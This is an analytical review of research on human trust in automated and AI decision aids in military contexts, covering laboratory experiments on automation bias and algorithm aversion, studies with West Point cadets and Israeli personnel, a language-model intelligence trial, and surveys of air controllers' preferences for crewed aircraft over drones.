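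In other experiments in the series, students instead recorded their own answer before seeing the program's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Of the students who had just learned that the program had performed far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored a program that had made half as many errors as they had.

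Dzindolet's team asked students to explain their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted themselves more than the program. Others felt they should be paid for their own work, which one called "more 'fair'". About 44% of students with a human adviser gave this kind of reason, compared with 17% of those with a machine. A commander has no similar reason to feel he should assess the enemy without help, so the 81% figure probably exaggerates how often officers would reject a better source because they didn't trust it.

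The researchers think students seemed to over-rely on the aid in one experiment and under-rely on it in the others because of when they saw its verdict. People can use a verdict as a shortcut if they see it first, but have less use for it once they have committed to an answer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. The experiments also measured different behaviour, since one recorded answers to individual slides and the others recorded a single choice about money.

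Their broader theory is that people compare an aid with themselves and use it if they think it is better. Both judgments can be wrong, because people tend to overestimate their own ability and initially expect machines to be nearly perfect. A more reliable aid will therefore not necessarily get more use. An analyst who believes he is right 95% of the time would see no reason to defer to software whose accuracy has improved from 75% to 90%.

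### After the aid makes a mistake

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies of the camouflage task with Cameron University students. The students initially considered the program trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions. Students who had learned why the program might make mistakes kept more of their trust and relied on it more.

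The explanation also raised trust when trust was not warranted. Knowing why a program made an error can help someone predict when the next one will occur. For example, an analyst who learns that software confuses shadows with people can check shadows more carefully. But knowing the reason can also just make the error seem excusable. An explanation improves calibration only if people rely less on the program where it is likely to fail and more elsewhere.

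Distrust does not always change what people do, however. John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review of trust in automation, and Neville Moray had students run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Each of three subsystems could run automatically or manually, and one of them failed periodically. According to the Army report, participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after failures. Some tended to use the automation and others to avoid it. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. A researcher who only asked about trust could therefore greatly overstate the effect of an error on behaviour.

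The pattern of errors may matter as well as their number. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third. The automation was right 87.5% of the time throughout for one group and 56.25% of the time throughout for another. Both groups relied on it too much. People whose automation alternated between the two rates every ten minutes watched it more carefully. If this carries over to intelligence work, people may scrutinize a sensor with a steady, mediocre record less than one whose performance visibly changes with the weather.

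### False alarms, misses and silence

A detection aid can report a target that is absent or miss one that is present. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer argued in the early 2000s that false alarms affect whether people act on an alarm, which he called "compliance", and that misses affect whether they depend on the absence of one, which he called "reliance". "Dependence on silence" is a clearer name for the second behaviour, because "reliance" usually covers both. A guard might run to the fence when a ground sensor sounds, which is compliance, or read a newspaper because the sensor is quiet, which is dependence on silence.

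Bayes' rule helps explain the difference. The table uses the command-post camera example again, with the same 5% chance before any report, but with a camera that is worse in two ways.

| Camera | Chance of a command post after a report | Chance after no report |
|---|---|---|
| Original: hit rate 90%, false-alarm rate 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| More false alarms: hit rate 90%, false-alarm rate 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
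| More misses: hit rate 60%, false-alarm rate 10% | 24% | 2.3% |

Extra false alarms more than halve the value of a report as evidence but hardly change what a user can infer when the camera reports nothing. Extra misses make a report somewhat less convincing and nearly quadruple the chance that an unreported building is a command post. A sensible user would therefore respond to false alarms mainly by checking reports before acting on them, and to misses mainly by continuing to look when there is no report. Some of what looks like lost trust is a reasonable adjustment. It becomes a problem when people ignore alarms that still deserve a check, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

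The two errors may also damage trust in different ways. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, describes compliance with alarms and dependence on silence as resting on two types of trust. It argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. On this view, a guard could lose faith in a sensor's alarms while still feeling safe when it is quiet. A single questionnaire item about how much he trusts the sensor would not distinguish between the two types of trust.

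It is less clear whether misses or false alarms do more harm overall. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested 140 people, 83 of them undergraduates and the rest recruited online. Participants searched pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank they could find. Software placed icons over targets, as a soldier's headset might, and its reliability varied in six steps from 25% to 100%. For one group, the software left some tanks unmarked. For the other, it marked every tank but also put tank icons over houses.

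False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Monfort and colleagues had predicted this because a bright icon over a house attracts the eye, and because people who see too many false icons may start to ignore correct ones. When the software misses a tank, the searcher only has to look for it unaided. They cite an earlier search experiment in which software that missed as many as 70% of targets still improved on unaided performance, presumably because it left people fewer targets to find.

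The two kinds of software were equally reliable only in that they made the same number of errors. At the 25% setting, the nine pictures used with the miss-prone version contained 36 tanks, and the software marked nine of them, so every icon was correct. The pictures used with the false-alarm-prone version contained nine tanks, and the software marked all of them along with 27 houses, so three in four icons were wrong but participants could safely ignore anything without an icon. The two groups therefore had different numbers of tanks to find and different best strategies. The result is good evidence that misleading icons impair visual search, but weaker evidence about which type of error is worse in general.

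Results have differed in other studies. Monfort and colleagues cite experiments in which false alarms and misses did similar harm, and a few in which people trusted a system prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found a marginal trend towards worse performance with miss-prone automation among air traffic controllers looking for aircraft on conflicting paths. Differences between the tasks may explain the mixed results. People searching a picture for tanks are looking at it anyway, so they may catch what the software missed, which is unlikely when someone has stopped watching because the alarm is silent.

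Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the system reports a target. In 1985 Robert Sorkin and David Woods showed mathematically that the threshold that works best for an aid alone does not always work best for the aid and its user together. A manufacturer could therefore improve a detector's test scores while making the headquarters that uses it less accurate.

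### Correct cues that hide other targets

An aid can also cause people to miss things when it is right. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, put 16 people, half of them military, in a virtual-reality room with a 270-degree display. They searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines while also performing a monitoring task. For half the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into a sighting mark once it came into view.

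The scene sometimes also contained a nuclear device. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, but it appeared rarely enough to be unexpected. The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but made them less likely to notice the device. Yeh and colleagues call this cognitive tunnelling. It was less severe when the symbols stayed attached to places in the landscape than when they kept a fixed position on the display.

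The experiment was small, and a still picture of hills is very different from a battlefield. But Yeh (2000) found the same pattern in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, and reported that the cue's reliability affected it. Further work in the series compared cues on a head-mounted display with cues on a screen below the user's line of sight. The head-mounted cues were more useful overall, but their overlaid images made small uncued targets harder to detect.

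Detection software can lead analysts to miss important objects even when none of its reports are false. Suppose software highlights every armoured vehicle in a day's drone footage without error. An analyst who goes from one highlight to the next may miss engineers unloading bridging equipment on a riverbank, because nobody trained the software to look for it. Measuring the software's accuracy on armoured vehicles would not reveal this problem. A fair test would have to include important objects that the software was never meant to find, and count how often its users noticed them.

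### Aids that give information and aids that recommend action

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman studied a decision that follows detection. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them, which the military calls sensor-to-shooter targeting. One form of automation organised the information needed for the choice. Three others gave advice on the choice, ranging from a list of options to a single recommendation. The automation was correct on either 60% or 80% of trials.

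When the automation was correct, people decided faster than they did by hand. When the 80% reliable version was wrong, their accuracy fell further with advice on what to do than with organised information alone. At 60% reliability, errors in either the advice or the information reduced accuracy. The usual explanation for the difference at 80% is that users given only information must finish the reasoning themselves and may notice an error as they do, while a recommendation that is usually right gives them less reason to check the raw data.

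Rovira and her co-authors advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information or some means of inspecting the data. This is reasonable for decisions where an error could kill someone. But the finding concerns the trials on which the automation failed, and a system that fails on one trial in five is still right on most of them. Whether its recommendations are worthwhile depends on how much faster or better decisions are on the remaining trials, and on how bad the mistakes are. The experiment also had only 18 participants, which makes it a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect in an operations room.

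In a flight-planning study, Layton, Smith and McCoy gave pilots a computer's poor plan for the rest of a route, and many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had no such plan. *A Framework of Automation Use* cites this as a mild form of automation bias, in which the machine's answer takes up too much of people's thinking even if they don't simply adopt it. A planning staff could similarly compare three variations on the software's recommended route through a valley and never consider a route that avoids the valley.

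### Workload

In multitasking research by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants over-relied on automation of constant reliability when they also had two other tasks to perform by hand, but not when they had only the automated task to watch. This suggests that much of the apparent complacency came from divided attention, and that reducing operators' workload might do more good than telling them to be vigilant.

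Dzindolet's team make a similar argument about effort. In their framework, extra tasks, tiredness and boredom make a job harder to do by hand, so people are more likely to leave it to the machine. A valuable outcome has the opposite effect, since it makes the effort worthwhile. They therefore predicted that disuse might be a bigger problem in combat than misuse, and that among highly motivated people "misuse may not exist at all". In support, they cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But soldiers in combat are often exhausted and overloaded too, and the framework does not specify which influence would be stronger.

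Relying more on automation under pressure can also be the right response. In the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) compared automation that was 70% and 90% reliable on demanding aviation tasks. Relying on the automation raised people's scores but did not make the work seem easier. People who judge an aid by how much effort it seems to save might therefore stop using one that is improving their results.

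Monfort and colleagues similarly found that the type of error in their tank search strongly affected performance but had less effect on how people rated their trust and workload. Soldiers might therefore not notice how much a badly tuned headset was harming their performance. The researchers had let participants practise with a very unreliable version beforehand, so that the first failures would be less of a shock, and had told them to "reset their trust" before each new system. Both steps probably made the trust ratings steadier than they would be in normal use.

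### The 70% threshold

In a widely cited 2007 paper, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses a situation or detects an event. They estimated that people with an aid less than about 70% reliable performed worse than people with no aid. Reliability mattered more under high workload, when people depended more on the aid and were less able to make up for its failures.

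The figure is an average over very different tasks. In an earlier dissertation on identifying battlefield vehicles, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) warned that the estimate needed more study before being applied to target search. The software that still helped while missing up to 70% of targets is a clear exception. In principle, people could avoid harm from a bad aid by ignoring it, so if they do worse with it than without it, either they could not ignore it or they did not know they should. Bright icons over houses are hard to ignore, and people can easily fail to notice that an icon is missing.

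A reliability threshold has no meaning until reliability is defined. Because command posts are rare, a useless camera that never reports one would easily pass a test that requires 70% of buildings to be classified correctly. Another camera might find every command post but raise false alarms on 40% of the other buildings. It would be right about 62% of the time and fail the test, although it would let the staff rule out more than half the buildings in the town.

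The value of an aid also depends on who uses it. An untrained student who sees a slide for less than a second may gain from a program that is right 75% of the time, while an experienced photo interpreter with an hour to study the image may not. The 70% figure is a useful warning that a poor aid can be worse than none, but it would be a mistake to make it a contract requirement for every sensor.

### When an enemy may have caused the error

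In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers spread the errors at random. An enemy will try to cause an error when it will do the most damage, and may leave a sensor alone for months so that its users come to trust it. A long record of accurate reports is therefore less reassuring when someone has an interest in deceiving the sensor.

Decoys raise a sensor's false-alarm rate, so a staff that suspects deception should give each report somewhat less weight, even without proof. The staff's response to a known error should also depend on its cause. If a camera mistakes a bakery for a military site because of glare, the staff learns something about how glare affects the camera, but if someone put aerials on the bakery as a decoy, the staff has to reconsider other reports from the same town.

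Few experiments have tested whether the cause of a decision aid's errors affects trust in it. In 2001 Ann Bisantz and Younho Seong studied trust in an aid whose faults they framed either as sabotage or as ordinary hardware and software failures. The design is valuable because it separates the cause of an error from the error itself. That distinction matters more in light of the experiment in which students learned why the contrast detector might err, since an innocent explanation, such as bad weather, could preserve trust in a sensor that an enemy had compromised. An enemy would probably prefer that explanation because it would help the deception continue.

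David Biros, Mark Daly and Gregg Gunsch examined manipulated data and workload together in 2004. According to Pearson (2016), they found that higher workload was linked to greater reliance on automation. This is worrying because an attacker can influence the workload as well as the data. He might stage several raids on the night he sends false tracks to a radar, so that the operators have less time to check whether the tracks are real.

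### From a student's screen to a headquarters

Most participants in this research were students, for whom a mistake might cost 50 cents in coupons. Dzindolet and colleagues called for tests in conditions closer to combat, with varying consequences for success and failure. Higher stakes could make people more careful or more reluctant to give up control, and it is hard to predict which from low-stakes experiments with students.

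Students also differ from officers in age and training. *Leading the Convoy*, a study of route choice with human and automated advice, recruited 126 undergraduates with an average age of 19 and 29 members of special operations forces with an average age of 38. A survey that Konaev and colleagues cite found that younger generations trust AI more than older ones, so student samples may overstate senior commanders' initial trust. In the virtual-reality search, the military participants remembered target positions more accurately and confidently than the civilians did, but the cues distracted both groups.

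Another difference is how often targets appear. Half the slides in the camouflage experiments contained a soldier. Where targets are rare, a much larger share of the same program's "present" responses would be false alarms, and users' trust might fall much faster than the students' did.

Researchers can tell laboratory participants the right answers, but an intelligence staff may never find out whether a building was a command post, particularly if it decided not to strike. False alarms are more likely than missed targets to come to light, because somebody goes to check an alarm. Staffs may therefore learn to distrust a sensor for its false alarms and never discover how many targets it misses.

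In a headquarters, several people also share the decision. One person watches the feed, another writes the report and a third briefs the commander, who may never see the sensor's error rate. Participants in the camouflage and tank experiments worked alone, so the results do not show whether colleagues would catch one another's mistakes or each assume that somebody else had checked. Konaev and colleagues reviewed American military research in 2021 and found that few programmes on autonomy or AI focused directly on trust between people and machines. They recommended more experiments under operational conditions.

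## Experiments comparing algorithmic and human advice

Researchers can test whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's by giving everyone the same advice and changing only whom or what it is said to come from. Dzindolet's team did this with students searching photographs for soldiers, but the human adviser was another student. More recent experiments have used a human analyst, and some have recruited cadets or serving soldiers.

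### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, run in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by their wings and tails, then practised on five pictures with no time limit, finding out after each one whether they were right. In the ten trials that followed, they had seven or ten seconds per picture, and one of these features was partly or fully hidden.

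After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm and whether its advice was right. They described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others as still going through it. In about one in nine trials, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

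Participants changed their answers in 23% of trials with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the rate for AI advice to depend on what people knew about AI, so they combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

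The curve shows reliance, which is only sometimes a mistake, since it includes changing a wrong answer to a right one. A separate analysis is better evidence that knowledge of AI improves calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, which ran to 1, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The evidence that reliance rises with a little knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls again among experts.

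It is also hard to say how much reliance would have been right. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would have given 2.5. People who do little better than chance have good reason to defer to an adviser that has passed extensive tests. However, the advice was right only half the time, so it differed from about half of the first answers, however accurate they were. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser shared, a 23% rate of changes means that they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. Participants who knew that the advice told them nothing about the correct answer would have ignored it. The descriptions did not reveal this, so people who gave way were often making sensible use of misleading information.

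People deferred most to the human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more to the algorithm when testing was described as incomplete. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained analyst, whom they expect to make mistakes. People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to how well the algorithm had been tested, while those with more trust relied on it more if it had been tested. An officer who distrusts AI may therefore be slow to respond to a good test report.

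People who got none of the practice aircraft right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The best scorers changed their answers about 20% of the time for the tested algorithm and 16% for the other. With the well-tested human analyst, the rate stayed at about 24% whatever people had scored, so skilled participants were evidently more willing to overrule a machine than a trained colleague.

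### The West Point experiment

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to do the task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that assumption at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which educates future Army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to do the same aircraft task, and 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

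| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from an AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when testing was incomplete | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
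| Followed wrong AI advice, as the model's prediction for trials where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They did so nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but whether it was human made hardly any difference. The gap between 6.1% and 6.5% could easily be chance. The young members of the public did not respond clearly to either factor. The researchers' summary statistics give higher overall rates of changed answers, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, and the researchers do not explain why.

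This experiment comes closest to directly answering whether future officers trust machines and people differently, and it suggests that they care more about an adviser's record than whether the adviser is human. But the rates at which participants changed their answers combine good changes with bad ones. Kahn and colleagues report how often participants followed wrong advice from the algorithm but not from the human analyst, so readers cannot tell whether the mistakes came from deference to machines in particular or to advisers in general. The experiment also could not show whether people relied on the adviser's silence, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

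Considering how well an adviser has been tested is a good habit only if the description of the testing is accurate. In this experiment, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other.

The cadets' stated attitudes only partly matched their behaviour. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of about 27. Cadets were also more worried that AI is dangerous. Yet they found it more exciting, and their average score on the overall trust index was slightly higher than the public's, at 0.61 compared with 0.59. Based on that index alone, one would have expected the cadets to rely on the algorithm at least as much as the public.

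### How often people followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The trial totals appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 such trials, close to the reported 516.

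Participants could make this error only in trials where the advice was wrong. If those were about half of the trials, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of roughly 258 (8%) and the public in 143 of roughly 796 (18%). This explains why the researchers' statistical model, which used only those trials, produced higher rates (8.3% and 18.2%) than a count across all trials. The model also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

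Even the higher rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, so the advice could not have misled them. If first answers were about as accurate as they had been in practice, the cadets would have been right at first in about 199 of their 258 trials and abandoned the right answer in about 10% of those. The public would have been right at first in about 414 of 796 trials and abandoned the right answer in about 35% of those. This estimate is rough because the timed trials may have been harder or easier than the practice ones, but it suggests that the published figures understate the gap between the two groups.

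The size of the gap is also uncertain because the estimate rests on only 20 errors by cadets. In the model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times the public's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with either a large difference or a fairly modest one.

### What the aversion figures count

The researchers also reported algorithm aversion, which they defined as rejecting correct advice, in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets'. They say they limited the analysis to trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers do not fit that description.

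The cadets' figure of 44.4% represents 229 trials. The algorithm gave them correct advice in only about 258 trials, so if all 229 were genuine refusals, the cadets' first answer must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of those 258. Their first answers were actually right 77% of the time. The count must therefore include many cadets who identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed, which is not aversion to the algorithm.

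Practice scores give a rough upper limit on the rate of genuine refusals. If cadets' first answers were wrong 23% of the time, such refusals could make up at most about 12% of their easier trials with AI advice. The corresponding limit for the public is about 24%. The actual rates would be lower because some people accepted the correction.

The aversion figures therefore cannot support the two conclusions that Kahn and colleagues draw from them: that people in both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to follow good advice. Either claim may be true, but to test them the researchers would need to count only trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence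 in one's own answer.

### Whether training explains the cadets' advantage

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction about AI made the cadets better calibrated, but say they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) was less cautious, treating the experiment as a demonstration that training works. It also described the adviser as a chatbot, when the advice was a one-line verdict on an aircraft. Horowitz told the outlet that the results suggest training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

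The experiment did not vary training. It compared cadets who had all been through West Point's programme with members of the public who had not, so any other difference between the groups could have produced the same result.

The most obvious difference is that the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less need for advice. A gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence that skill is not the whole explanation. But five practice pictures are a crude test of ability. A cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft in the long run might easily score three or five on them. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of a real difference in skill, and the rest appears as an effect of attending West Point.

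The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to dismiss than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Between 2022 and 2025, millions of students began using chatbots and catching them in errors, so a civilian student surveyed in 2025 might also have been warier of an algorithm than one surveyed in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI changed little in those years. But they also say that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background "undoubtedly" reflect greater exposure to AI tools since the first survey.

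The two samples also differed in nationality. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the model did not adjust for country. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets were answering a request from their course director, whereas the anonymous members of the online panel had less reason to concentrate on the tail of an aeroplane. Their practice scores, which were close to guessing, suggest as much.

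The idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets has a further problem. Once the model controlled for group membership, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. If knowledge were protective, the better-informed members of each group should have made fewer errors. However, the model tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed the curve in the 2022 results.

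Researchers could remove several of these doubts by comparing cadets with American students of the same age in the same month and paying both groups for correct answers. To isolate the effect of training, they would have to assign cadets to it at random and test them afterwards. Until then, the study is fair evidence that one group of future officers followed wrong advice less often than the public, but it does little to explain why.

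### Decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a reconstruction of an AI decision-support system that a military had used for targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, this result is "contrary to widespread fears of automation bias".

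This experiment was much closer to real targeting than the aircraft task because of its participants and replica system. Participants would show aversion if they demanded more of the algorithm than of an equally reliable analyst. Greater caution about a dangerous strike is not enough to show aversion, because the threshold for striking should rise with the harm a mistake would do.

A small difference in trust could also produce a large difference in decisions when the stakes are high. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 92% likely to be real when an analyst recommends it and 85% likely when an algorithm does. If he requires a probability of at least 50%, he approves both recommendations. If he requires at least 90% because the building may be full of families, he approves only the analyst's. An experimenter who counted approvals would see no aversion to the algorithm in the first case and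 complete aversion in the second, even though the officer's trust in it was the same in both.

The Israeli researchers also found that adding explanations to the system's recommendations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but the contrast detector experiments showed that explanations can also create unwarranted trust in an aid. A full test would therefore include wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations to see whether officers reject them.

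People may also ignore advice entirely. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations involving lethal force and monitored what they did, because earlier work on AI and moral decisions had relied on surveys. They concluded that people working with an AI decision aid may not consider its data at all, contrary to what most researchers assume. The aircraft experiments could not have shown this, because the advice appeared on the screen and participants had to confirm or change their answer before continuing, whereas an officer in a simulation can look elsewhere. Ignoring a tool has the same effect on the decision as distrusting it, but a designer who mistakes inattention for distrust might work on the tool's accuracy when the problem is that people are not reading it.

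### Language models and intelligence analysis

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a tool based mainly on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and summarise documents. The participants were German soldiers, most or all of them students on a master's course in intelligence. They had 30 minutes to brief an imaginary commander on the poison gas attack of April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful, and the rest mentioned the attack in passing or covered something else.

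Fourteen soldiers could ask the tool questions in ordinary language, read automatic summaries and see the names of people and places highlighted. Another 15 used the same interface with keyword search but no AI functions. Everyone had to cite a source for each answer. Seven experienced military analysts had earlier done the same exercise with no time limit, taking almost four hours on average. The researchers used the analysts' answers as the marking key.

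Soldiers with the AI tool scored an average of 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for those without it. They did clearly better on short factual questions, such as how many people the attack on Khan Shaykhun had injured, but no better on questions that called for an argument. They also came closer to the experts when estimating how likely various claims were to be true, though this difference was barely statistically significant. With 29 participants and one scenario, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The marking key was also based on what experts believed after reading the same articles, which may not always match what happened.

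Unlike experiments that change only the label on the advice, this one tested whether a tool helps. A soldier with a capable human assistant might have scored just as well. Nitzl and colleagues' comparison of the experts' four hours with the soldiers' half hour does not support their inference that AI can save time, because the experts had no deadline and the soldiers without AI had the same half hour.

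Both groups reported similar confidence in their judgements, given the quality of the information, even though one group's answers were better. The experts were more confident than either group. Nitzl and colleagues think the deadline may have left everyone worried about articles they had not read. That seems likely, and it makes the ratings a poor measure of trust in the tool, because a soldier could trust the search function completely and still doubt the newspaper articles.

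The researchers included two questions with false premises. One was about which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The other was about signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and there were none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that looked like a reply. When a tool always produces an answer, its answer is no evidence that the question's premise is true. A staff that asks "where is the second command post?" could receive a location, with a source attached, for a post that does not exist.

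Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers repeated these wrong answers, so the experiment does not measure automation bias. Some of the soldiers' comments show how visible mistakes affected use. Three said they had planned to use the highlighted names to find relevant articles but gave up, for reasons such as the software labelling people as places, an error anyone can spot at a glance. A false answer in fluent German takes much longer to detect, and the soldiers rated the search function higher than the highlighting. Users may therefore abandon a function with obvious but mostly harmless faults and keep relying on one with hidden faults.

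Staff colleges have also begun trying general language models in planning. The US Army's Command and General Staff College used them in wargaming, where a staff plays out each possible plan against the enemy's likely responses. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes the trial as a blueprint for making that analysis faster, deeper and more rigorous. It is an account by enthusiasts, and producing more analysis in less time does not necessarily lead to a better plan.

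Experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from Army Northern Command had less favourable results. Military Strategy Magazine reports that the models could not calculate reliably, did not truly reason about geography, and could not dependably remember anything beyond the limited amount of text they can process at once. These are serious faults in a planning aid, because a plan depends on distances, fuel, timings and decisions the staff made several days earlier. Separate software for routes and supplies could compensate for some of these faults. The two accounts are compatible if models are useful for suggesting how an enemy might react but poor at working out when a brigade will reach a bridge. A staff would then need what Lee and See call functional specificity, trusting the model for the first task and checking it on the second. That may be difficult when the model's answers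 to both sound equally confident.

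## Surveys of officers, cadets and air controllers

Unlike most participants in those experiments, air controllers have depended on remote sensors for their own safety. These troops, whom the American forces call joint terminal attack controllers, travel with ground units and direct aircraft on to targets that may be only a few dozen metres away. Joint fires observers help them by locating and describing targets. In 2014 and early 2015 Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who study military technology and decision-making, surveyed about 450 controllers and observers from all the American services. They asked whether respondents would prefer support from crewed aircraft or drones in various situations.

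### A preference for crewed aircraft

In scenarios that put both the aircrew and the ground troops at high risk, 63% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft. The rest preferred a drone or had no preference. When the enemy was close and there was a high risk of hitting friendly troops, almost 90% wanted a crewed aircraft. The 63% is in some ways more surprising, because a drone would have kept the aircrew out of danger. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10, an attack aircraft built to support ground troops, than ten flown by remote control.

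Macdonald and Schneider first presented these results in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017 as "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones", and the full study appeared as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. Replying to critics in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), they separated confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use one for it. Their "confidence" is close to what Lee and See call trust, and their "trust" is what Lee and See call an intention to rely. A controller could therefore think a drone perfectly capable and still ask for an A-10. But someone who prefers an A-10 may also be quite willing to use a drone, so the first article's title was an overstatement even by their own definition of trust.

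Some of the preference may have been for one aircraft. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, published write-in answers from what appears to be the same survey. Of more than 100 answers, 48% named the A-10 and 13% the AC-130, another aircraft designed mainly to support ground troops. The armed drones that respondents might have worked with were all versions of the Predator, which began as a reconnaissance aircraft. Controllers who preferred a purpose-built attack aircraft to a converted reconnaissance aircraft were not necessarily expressing a view about people and machines.

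The question about ten remote-controlled A-10s partly avoids this problem because it keeps the aircraft the same. However, the remote pilots would still have had to watch the ground through cameras, which *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes as looking through a "soda straw". The video is sharp but shows only a small area, whereas a pilot in a cockpit can take in the surroundings much faster. A controller with troops on three sides of a target might reasonably want the wider view.

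### Comfort and shared danger

Macdonald and Schneider thought capability was only part of the explanation. A crewed aircraft overhead gave ground troops a "warm fuzzy" feeling of comfort. Controllers wanted pilots who had something to lose, and some described drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below. Most knew a person was flying the drone, and a few knew the pilots personally, so they were not simply afraid that nobody was in charge.

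An opinion piece excerpted in MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) expresses the same feeling. Its two writers had come to appreciate drone crews, but said "we never once prayed that they be brave." They wrote that a drone pilot whose aircraft is hit loses a picture on a monitor and might curse his luck.

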